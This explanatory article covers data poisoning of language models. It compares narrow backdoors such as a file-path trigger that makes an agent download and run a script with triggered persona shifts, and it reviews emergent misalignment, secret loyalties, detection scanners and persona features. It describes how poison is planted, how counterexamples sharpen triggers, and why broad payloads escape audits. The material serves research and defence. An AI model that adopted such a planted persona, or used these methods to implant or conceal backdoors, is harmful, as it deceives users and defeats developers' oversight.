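# Data poisoning that changes a language model's whole persona

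## Background: poisoned training data, triggers and personas

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, generate text by predicting what comes next. They learn from far more text than any team could read, much of it from strangers. An attacker who gets examples into that text can teach a model one odd reaction to a secret phrase. In some cases the examples change the model's general character, so that its values and manner differ even on tasks unrelated to the poisoned examples. Either change can stay hidden until a certain phrase or context appears.

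### How developers train a model, and who can write into the data

Training runs in stages, and each stage draws on different data from different people.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its learned numerical weights, to reduce the error in these predictions (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens, from sources that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler fetched, and third-party datasets. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists GitHub, where programmers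 share code, and Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets. Anyone who can publish a web page, a code repository or a public dataset therefore has some chance of getting text into pretraining data, although both companies filter what they collect.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to produce similar answers. OpenAI reports that its vendors and experienced professionals create some of its data, and that its own earlier models and some third-party models generate more. An attacker at this stage has to be a contractor or vendor, compromise one, or corrupt a model that writes examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025)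 think that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but they add that the practicality of this is less studied than that of poisoning the web.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The people who supply this data are mostly paid raters, such as the crowd workers described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, who choose between answers. Users also contribute when they click a thumbs-up button, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists upvoted Reddit comments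 and the judgements of other AI models as further sources. Almost anybody can contribute as a user. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could plant invented facts in a model and push the code it writes towards insecure practices for all users.

Many current training pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or shell commands. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Anyone who supplies the tasks or the scoring rules can tamper with this training, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data at this stage is enough to implant a hidden behaviour.

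The later stages can be small and still determine how a model behaves. Türkoğlu's figures for the largest version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, show that supervised fine-tuning took about 0.13% as much computation as pretraining, and reinforcement learning about 1.6%. Yet raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3, its predecessor, with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Poison from pretraining can still survive clean later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then put their models through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In their largest model, the more effective of the two attacks worked as well at the end as it had after supervised fine-tuning.

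### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose a town library trains an assistant to answer questions about loans, opening hours and local history. The assistant is patient and plain-spoken, and it admits when it has no answer. In a data poisoning attack, a prankster posts 300 pages on local-history forums, knowing that the library collects those forums for training. The *poison count* is 300, and if the library trains on 3 million pages, the *poison fraction* is 0.01%. The prankster never touches the library's software, which matters for the choice of defence. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

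In one version of the prank, every planted page links an invented seaside town, Port Hollis, to a recipe for plum jam. After training, the assistant answers any question that mentions Port Hollis with the recipe. It still answers other questions normally, such as a visitor's question about parking. A *trigger* is a phrase, format or context that switches on a hidden behaviour, and the *payload* is that behaviour. Here the trigger is the town's name and the payload is the recipe. A trigger tied to one specific payload makes a *narrow backdoor*.

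A trigger can be a fixed name, but Fendley and colleagues also include properties such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string of characters, which an attacker must place where the model will read it, with a family of ordinary-looking file paths that the victim's own request would supply. The file-path trigger needs no action from the attacker after training, and it also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned text.

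A *persona* is the stable pattern of values, manner and goals that a model shows across unrelated tasks. The library's assistant, for example, is patient, speaks plainly and readily admits ignorance. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use the word often but vaguely. They define it similarly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have the same persona. The library's assistant would likewise keep its persona if it used shorter sentences for a child, but not if it became indifferent to the truth. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant, though they are unsure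 how complete this account is.

Suppose the prankster's pages have a larger effect and turn the assistant into a boastful sea captain who values a good story over the truth. It exaggerates the size of the book collection, invents a shipwreck in the town's history and brags about renewing a loan, although no planted page mentioned loans. This is a *persona shift*, a change in the assistant's pattern of behavior across many tasks, caused by training data. If the shift appears only when a question mentions Port Hollis, it is a *triggered persona shift*. The staff would notice a shift that affected every conversation within a morning, but they may not notice a triggered one for months.

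### Three measures, and why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with three basic measures.

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. If the captain answers 188 of 200 questions that mention Port Hollis, the rate is 94%.

*Accuracy on clean inputs* is measured on tests without the trigger, and papers use the term in two senses. Fendley and colleagues mean the model's performance on its normal task. Souly and colleagues, who trained models to switch from English to German when a trigger appears, mean the share of trigger-free tests in which the model does not switch. A backdoor meant to stay hidden needs both figures to be high, so the table below lists them separately.

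*Accuracy on near-miss triggers* is the share of tests with a similar but wrong trigger in which the model behaves normally. In the library example, the near-miss triggers would be questions about Port Hollins or Hollis Street. A low figure helps the defender, because a tester who does not know the trigger may set off the payload with something close to it. The tester needs almost the exact trigger if the figure is high. Souly and colleagues found that near-miss accuracy stayed high with their language-switching backdoors.

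The numbers in this table are invented. They compare an honestly trained library assistant with one that carries the triggered sea captain.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly (1,000 questions) | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| No captain when the trigger is absent (the same 1,000 questions) | 100% | 99.9% |
| No captain on near-miss triggers (200 questions) | 100% | 98.5% |
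| Attack success rate (200 questions with the trigger) | 0% | 94% |

On ordinary questions, the two models differ by two answers in a thousand. Chance alone moves a score of this size by about 0.9 percentage points in a test of 1,000 questions, so the library can't learn anything from the difference. The test in the bottom row separates the models immediately, but only someone who already knows the trigger can run it. If one real question in 100,000 mentions Port Hollis, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and even then the library could easily dismiss a single strange answer as a glitch.

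Hu and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned. On general ability tests after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. By the end of training, the trigger made of ordinary file paths had an attack success rate of 92.7%, compared with 10.5% for the rare-string trigger. On matching prompts without a trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

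An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Hu and colleagues ran each triggered prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once, reasoning that a working agent encounters a trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs only one hit. Under this rule, a payload with a 5% chance of appearing on each independent attempt would have a success rate of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they count attempts in the same way.

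### From image classifiers to changes of character

Attacks on training data predate language models, and early ones targeted spam filters. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the neural-network backdoor in *BadNets* (2017), which considered a customer paying an untrustworthy supplier to train an image classifier. Their backdoored street-sign classifier was about as accurate as a normal one on clean images, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and they concluded that validation tests alone could not expose the attack. The street-sign backdoor also partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. Backdoors for language models followed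 from 2020. According to Fendley and colleagues, the earliest inserted particular words to make a model misclassify a text. By 2024, as Souly and colleagues recount, researchers had planted backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and pretraining. In *BadNets* the attacker ran the training, whereas in the experiments of Souly and of Hu the attacker only contributes data and the victim trains the model. Hu and colleagues' payload is also more serious, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program on the user's machine.

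Until 2025 the payload was typically one behaviour that the attacker had chosen in advance, such as a wrong label, gibberish or compliance with harmful requests. Then Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues accidentally found a much broader effect. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with unlabelled security flaws, and the model went on to praise Nazis and recommend enslaving humans in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The team named the effect emergent misalignment. It means that an attacker who poisons training data may not have to write out each bad behaviour they want the model to show.

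### The defender's four decisions

A defender who trains a model first decides which data to admit, and so which websites, vendors, raters and users may write into each stage. They then decide what to filter out before training begins. After training, they decide how to test the model, knowing that both library assistants would pass an ordinary exam. Finally, they decide whether to release it, which may involve first trying to repair it and judging whether the repair worked. Someone who downloads a finished model can only test it and decide whether to use it, because its developer has already chosen and filtered the data.

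## How a persona shift differs from a narrow backdoor

Once someone has seen the plum-jam recipe, the library's staff can search every past answer for it. A model playing the boastful sea captain can brag about parking in one answer and about shipwrecks in the next without repeating a sentence, so the staff would have to recognise a manner rather than a specific text. The table shows this difference and four related ones for typical cases, though some attacks don't fit clearly into either column.

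| | Narrow backdoor | Triggered persona shift |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of payload | One output or one simple rule | A trait that colours answers to many unrelated requests |
| Form of trigger | A phrase, a format or a family of similar strings | The same, or any context that resembles the bad training data |
| How success is measured | Count the triggered tests that produce the payload | Have a judge rate how strongly the trait shows |
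| Attacker's control | The attacker chooses the exact output | The attacker chooses the trait, and the model composes each answer |
| What a defender can search for | The payload, the trigger or both | The trigger, or a change of character in some contexts |

### Breadth of payload

Hu and colleagues studied a modern example of a narrow payload, in which the attacker wants the trigger to produce the same download-and-run command whatever the user asked for. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, a small fraction of it poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. The poison was either sample conversations that show the behaviour or ordinary prose that states the link between trigger and command as fact. When the trigger was made of ordinary file paths, the prose reached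 a success rate of 92.7% in the largest model, and the sample conversations reached 3.2%.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor with a broad payload, which they call a persona switch. They fine-tuned two openly available chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on three traits: evil, sycophantic (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucinating (confident invention of facts). For each trait, they used 500 examples in which a trigger precedes a harmless question and the answer shows the trait, and 500 in which the same questions appear without the trigger and the answers are normal. Only the trigger therefore indicates which kind of answer to give. The 500 triggered answers share a manner and an intent, but no text that the model could simply memorise.

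How far the triggered trait spreads is less certain. In separate experiments without triggers, Su and colleagues trained models on questions about health, careers or car maintenance. The trait also appeared in subjects outside the training data, though the evil trait was weaker than the other two. Their main chart for the persona switch covers only the health domain. Their other evidence for the switch is a test on harmful requests, which added other text to each prompt besides the trigger.

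### Form of trigger

The form of a trigger is a poor guide to its payload. Su and colleagues used single words and short phrases, much as older backdoors did. Hu and colleagues used a whole family of file paths to trigger a single command. In the largest model after supervised fine-tuning, paths that weren't in the poisoned text triggered the command for 92.0% of requests, compared with 92.2% for paths that were. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions two more unusual triggers from earlier research: several short strings spread across a conversation, and the act of fine-tuning the model.

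A persona shift can also have a trigger that nobody chose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined common ways to prevent or cure emergent misalignment. The treated models behaved well on standard tests, but they could still misbehave as broadly as untreated ones when a prompt resembled the original bad data. An attacker might get a hidden persona this way without designing a trigger. But a defender who finds the bad data also learns roughly which contexts to test.

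Some of the triggers in the persona switch experiment name the persona, including the one in the paper's worked example. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned what such a phrase means, so the phrase may work partly as an instruction to play a villain, which a rare word would not. Su and colleagues list both descriptive and arbitrary triggers but don't separate their results by trigger, so their experiment is weaker evidence for arbitrary triggers than for descriptive ones. Descriptive triggers are also easier for testers to guess.

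### How success is measured

A narrow payload is easy to count. Hu and colleagues counted theirs with a program that looks for the download-and-run command containing the attacker's address. They also used another model to check whether the commands found would work, and 98.5% of those produced with the file-path trigger passed. The table gives their results for that trigger at the end of training, averaged over three training runs for each size.

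| Model size (parameters) | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 tries succeeded. A single try succeeded about half the time. If that chance were the same for every request, 32 tries would almost always include a success. But all 32 failed for about 7% of requests, so the backdoor must work often on some requests and hardly ever on others. Results also varied between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

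The backdoor was very specific in Hu and colleagues' tests. On a standard set of 300 ordinary command prompts, the poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0% of samples at every size and at every stage after pretraining. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with the trigger present. However, the reported controls don't include a near-miss test, which would use setup requests with similar paths that lack the crucial name. This matters because the file-path tests were requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer, while the trigger-free tests were general terminal tasks.

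The rare-string trigger succeeded for only 10.5% of requests, but the same difference in tasks complicates the comparison. For that trigger, the researchers used terminal tasks unrelated to the payload and removed any that asked for a download or an installation. Some of the gap between the two rates may come from the requests rather than the triggers.

A persona has no fixed string to count, so Su and colleagues used a *trait expression score*. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and rates the trait from 0 (absent) to 100 (strong), or marks the answer as a refusal. The researchers don't simply take the judge's first choice. They look at the probability *p*ₛ that the judge gives to each whole-number score *s*, and calculate a weighted average:

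trait expression score = Σ(*s* × *p*ₛ) ÷ Σ*p*ₛ, summed over *s* = 0 to 100

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 80, 0.3 to a score of 90 and 0.2 to "refusal". The result is (80 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.3) ÷ 0.8, or about 84. The researchers leave out an answer if the numerical scores have a total probability below 0.25, as when the judge gives "refusal" a probability close to 1.

This score measures how strongly the model shows a trait, whereas an attack success rate measures how often an attack works. An average of 50 could mean that every answer was moderately sycophantic, or that half were extremely sycophantic and half were normal. The score also depends on how the judge interprets the trait. It leaves out clear refusals, so it doesn't show how often the model declined to answer.

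Without the trigger, scores for all three traits stayed near baseline in both models. With the trigger, the score for the intended trait rose sharply and the other two stayed low. Su and colleagues present these results in a chart without exact values. The chart supports the claim that the trigger works and is selective, but the results can't be compared precisely with the 92.7% figure.

### The comparison with older backdoors

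Su and colleagues also compared their triggered models directly. They gave the models 100 harmful requests and counted how often each one supplied usable harmful content.

| Backdoor | Success with trigger, Llama / Qwen | Refusals without trigger, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 89% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Hallucinating persona | 82% / 88% | 92% / 96% |
| Sycophantic persona | 58% / 44% | 96% / 96% |
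| Older backdoor, short trigger | 0% / 0% | 100% / 98% |
| Older backdoor, long trigger | 0% / 0% | 96% / 96% |

The older method, from Cao, Cao and Chen's *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023), uses a trigger that is meant to make a model comply with any harmful request. Su and colleagues attribute the zeros to their strict criterion, which counts an answer as a failure if it agrees to the request but then gives nothing useful. The older backdoors typically produced answers of this kind, with one sentence of agreement.

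The criterion is sensible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also told their judge to reject empty promises, and they still reported success rates of 91% to 99% for the same two kinds of trigger. They used different models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2. A form of training data that worked on Llama 2 made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree without supplying any content, so they had to change the data for that model. The zeros may therefore mean that an old method transferred badly to newer models, and they are poor evidence that narrow backdoors in general can't produce harmful content.

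Su and colleagues tested the persona models with both the trigger and a *persona-aligned prompt*, extra text written to suit the character, such as a demand for total certainty for the hallucinating persona. This text had almost no effect on the original models, whose success rates were 0% or 1%, so the training clearly mattered. But the persona alone may not be enough. For a model with the evil trait always switched on, the researchers' examples of failed attacks were direct harmful requests without the extra text. The comparison has no result for the trigger by itself, and it is unclear from the paper whether the older backdoors received the same extra text.

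The 44% to 95% figures therefore measure the combined effect of a trigger, a learned persona and a matching prompt. They show that this combination is dangerous in models that otherwise refuse at least 92% of harmful requests, but they don't establish that a persona shift is a stronger attack than a narrow backdoor tuned to the same model.

### How precisely the attacker controls the result

With a narrow backdoor, the attacker chooses the output before training. In the attack that Hu and colleagues tested, that output is a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's own server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same memorised command can steal files one month and do something else the next. The researchers didn't test payloads that the model would have to write anew for each situation, such as a subtle security flaw suited to each program it edits. They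 leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could plant such behaviour as durably.

An attacker who plants a persona can choose the trait but not the specific outputs it produces. In the persona switch experiment, the choice of trait was fairly precise, since the trigger for one trait barely raised the others. But a sycophantic model agrees with whatever its user already believes, which the attacker doesn't control, and a hallucinating model may not invent the particular falsehood the attacker wants. A general trait is therefore poorly suited to making a model recommend one company's product or run one command.

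### What a defender can search for

A defender can look for a fixed payload even without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent has to issue the malicious command for the attack to work, so a monitor can check commands before they run. A persona shift may offer no comparable point to check, because an answer that flatters a user into a bad decision can consist entirely of harmless-looking sentences.

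Searching for the trigger is also easier when the payload is fixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests pieces of that text as possible triggers. A trigger for a fixed response makes the model's output much less random than usual, which is one of the signs the scanner uses. This sign is weaker for an open-ended payload because many answers remain possible, and Microsoft reports that such backdoors are harder to reconstruct.

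The scanner's developers found that incomplete or corrupted triggers often work too, which shortens the search. Cao and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 with a long-sentence trigger, which had a 96.3% success rate when complete. The rate fell to 86.7% when they removed a quarter of the words, 63.3% when they removed half, and 8.3% when they removed three quarters. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoors needed a more exact trigger, so a defender can't count on inexact triggers working, though they are worth trying.

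Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover from a model's own output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text mentioned the series but lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The test covered only sampling, not a complete scanner, but it suggests that defenders may learn little by waiting for such a trigger to appear in a model's output.

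With a persona shift, a defender can instead look for the change of character itself, by comparing the model's behaviour across many contexts or by measuring its internal activity. Either approach works best if the defender can guess which trait to look for.

### From a fixed trigger to a general loyalty

Many attacks fall between the two columns of the first table. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place them on a spectrum by how general the payload is. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is at one end. The other end is a *secret loyalty*, in which a model appears to work normally but covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group in whatever way suits the situation. A *narrow secret loyalty*, which serves one person but only under certain conditions, is between them.

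Other experiments have tested backdoors of varying breadth. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Two make the model output a fixed sentence, and two change only the case of its letters. Two others switch the language to French or German, which changes every word but can leave the meaning unchanged, and the last two push the content towards positive or negative situations. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a short phrase makes a model agree with whatever answer the user has suggested, right or wrong. This is one form of sycophancy, and it is easy to score because each question has a known answer. The older backdoor that Su and colleagues used for comparison is broader, since its trigger is meant to make the model help with any harmful request. The persona switch is broader still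 and affects harmless questions too.

Lamerton and Roger studied a case between a narrow backdoor and a persona shift. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician. In new test conversations that met these conditions, all three models encouraged such action about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1% where the user supported a different politician.

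This precision came from training on counterexamples. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without them, the behaviour appeared in 77% of the intended conversations, but also in 22% of those without an extreme user and 19% of those with the wrong politician. They think the last figure may be nearer 13%, because their judge model reported the behaviour too often. The mistakes clustered around politicians similar to the intended one, which suggests that the model had learned a loyalty to a type of politician. An attacker who wants a broad payload to activate only under specific conditions apparently has to include counterexamples in the training data.

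The same researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give one fixed sentence in response to another. This backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. Two details make it less clear-cut:

- The trigger changed along with the payload. Recognising a fixed sentence is much easier than judging whether a user is extreme and which politician would benefit, so the experiment can't say how much of the extra training each task required.
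- The fixed backdoor was leaky at first. It misfired on as many as 21% of ordinary inputs at around 1,000 examples, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000. An attacker who needs the backdoor to stay hidden would have to continue well past the point where it first works.

The persona switch also suggests that a broad change in behavior is not necessarily harder to train than a narrow one, since 500 triggered examples were enough to produce a marked change of character. The models and measurements differ too much for an exact comparison. But flattery and villainy are common in ordinary text, so a model may need less training to adopt one of them than to learn an unfamiliar rule about whom to help and when.

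The spectrum also combines the number of situations that activate an attack with the number of forms the resulting behaviour can take, although the two can vary separately. The file-path backdoor has a wide family of triggers but produces a single command, while the persona switch has a particular trigger word or phrase and produces many different answers. A wider range of triggers makes a defender more likely to come across the attack by accident, and a wider range of behaviours makes it harder to recognise as an attack.

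### Does breadth help the attacker?

The first argument that a persona shift differs from a narrow backdoor is that it has no fixed signature. A defender who finds a malicious command can block it, search old records for it and trace it back to the training data. Finding one sycophantic answer is much less useful, because the next will use different words and ordinary models flatter people too. Lamerton and Roger found the loyalty they had trained into a model very hard to expose by questioning unless the auditor already knew which politician it served. A persona shift can also affect behavior in situations the attacker never foresaw, as the sea captain persona did with loans.

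However, a broad persona shift gives the attacker less control and is more likely to be noticed. The evil answers in the persona switch data are openly malicious, and someone who had asked about a sore ankle would probably notice one. With enough conversations, users will probably report even a trait that few of them notice. If one in 100 users who meet the triggered persona reports something odd, the chance of at least one report after 100 such conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who hopes to influence many people needs many such conversations, while the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment has to run only once to compromise a machine.

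An attacker's best choice of payload depends on the goal and on how conspicuous the trait is. A fixed command is better for breaking into a particular computer. A broad payload makes more sense for slightly shifting many people's decisions, provided that the trait can pass for an ordinary fault. Users already expect some flattery and errors from a chatbot and may never report them, so sycophancy and invented facts deserve at least as much of a defender's attention as the evil persona. This holds even though the evil persona had the highest success rate in the tests with harmful requests.

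## Why narrow training data can change a whole persona

In the persona switch experiment, every triggered answer showed the trait that the researchers wanted the model to learn. In emergent misalignment, the training examples contain only one narrow fault, such as insecure code, but the model develops a bad character that shows in conversations about money, marriage or boredom. An attacker could therefore plant a harmful persona with data that contains no harmful opinions, and a reviewer looking for hateful text would find only bad code.

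### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's team reported the effect in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, they asked the model to rate its own work. It rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment. The low alignment score led the researchers to try the unrelated questions that revealed its bad character.

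*Conditional misalignment* describes two control datasets that help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the team's standard questions. The educational dataset contained the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The request also matters, because an assistant is behaving badly when it slips a vulnerability into an unsuspecting user's program but not when it supplies a teaching example on request.

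A simple loss of safety training doesn't explain the result either. A jailbroken model complies with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, but was more misaligned in several other tests, including free conversation and a test of deception.

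The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a trigger. This model gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time without the trigger, but more often than the original insecure-code model when the trigger was present. The training data paired the trigger only with insecure code, yet the trigger also brought out the rest of the misaligned persona.

### Why a general change may be easy to learn

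Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable. The usual measure is the loss on an answer, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer, so the loss falls as the probability rises. Many internal changes would lower the loss on insecure code. The model could acquire a bad coding habit and stay the same in every other way, or it could become the sort of character who does harm in general. The persona account explains why training might produce the general change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, set it out roughly like this:

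1. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones.
2. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours any change that makes such code more probable. Strengthening a malicious character does this, because a malicious speaker is more likely to write harmful code than a helpful one.
3. The malicious character brings its other habits with it, so answers about money and marriage change too.

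A toy calculation shows how quickly this could work. Suppose a model is a blend of two characters, a helper and a saboteur, and the saboteur has a weight of 0.1%. On an ordinary coding task, the helper writes a particular flaw 2% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. The probability of the flaw is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 2%, so the loss on an example with the flaw is about 3.9. If training shifts all the weight to the saboteur, the probability rises to 50% and the loss falls to 0.7.

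The saboteur is 25 times as likely as the helper to write each flawed example. If the model updated its weights on the two characters by Bayes' rule, each example would multiply the odds of the saboteur by 25. The odds would start at 1 to 999 and reach about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, after three examples. The same calculation also gives the right result for the educational dataset, where the user asks for flawed code. Both characters write it about equally often when asked, so the examples barely favour the saboteur and the weights barely change.

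Real training adjusts parameters in small steps rather than calculating odds in this way. Even after 6,000 examples, most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, so the model hadn't simply swapped one character for another. The toy model also doesn't explain why the change spreads beyond code. The helper could learn to write the flaw half the time in coding tasks while staying helpful elsewhere, and the loss would fall to the same 0.7. The insecure-code dataset contains only coding tasks, so a narrow change and a general one could likewise reach the same loss on it. The persona account therefore needs to explain why training would reach the general change more easily.

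One reason is that the model already represents bad character traits before fine-tuning, so the new data doesn't have to create them. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that track how strongly it shows a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, and could extract them after just 0.22% of pretraining. The early vectors differed a good deal from the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model's activity still made it express the traits more strongly. A direction for "evil" therefore forms early in pretraining, and ordinary safety training doesn't remove it.

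Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Training in many of these areas made the model broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a fine-tuning dataset of written answers. Answers written by a model told to be harmful might also carry subtle traces of those instructions. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", probably because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" or similar persona in their written reasoning.

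*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment was a lower-loss solution than misbehaviour confined to the training subject. Drake and Eberstadt's own results suggest that this depends on how the developer trains the model.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues first checked that the effect didn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics, and then write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect, and they are also harder to spot when people screen data by eye. A version of GPT-4o without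 safety training was affected about as much, so the erosion of that training can't be the only cause.

They then looked for the internal change. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained such a network on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, and narrowed it down as follows:

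1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and calculated how much the average activity of each feature had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They *steered* the original GPT-4o with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.
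4. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

Steering replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength. A positive *α* adds the feature and a negative one takes it away.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona feature, responded most to speech by morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreak attempts that ask the model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The subtraction result is more convincing, because the researchers had picked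 the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, and some features had to rank highest.

The result still needed a control, because strongly altering a model's activations might produce nasty answers whichever feature is added. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models and compared features chosen for their meaning with 50 random ones per model. Both groups came from the same pool of features that had risen most. For each feature, they found the highest misalignment rate that steering achieved without making the model incoherent. The table gives the average of these rates for each group.

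| Model | Features chosen for their meaning | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Although the averages are low, the features varied widely in their effects. About 80% of the chosen features had little effect, but one feature in the larger Gemma 3 27B caused misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning caused them at most 35% of the time. Subtracting a single feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced their rates of misaligned answers to close to 1%. Persona-like features can therefore cause and suppress broad misalignment in several model families, and this isn't a general side effect of steering.

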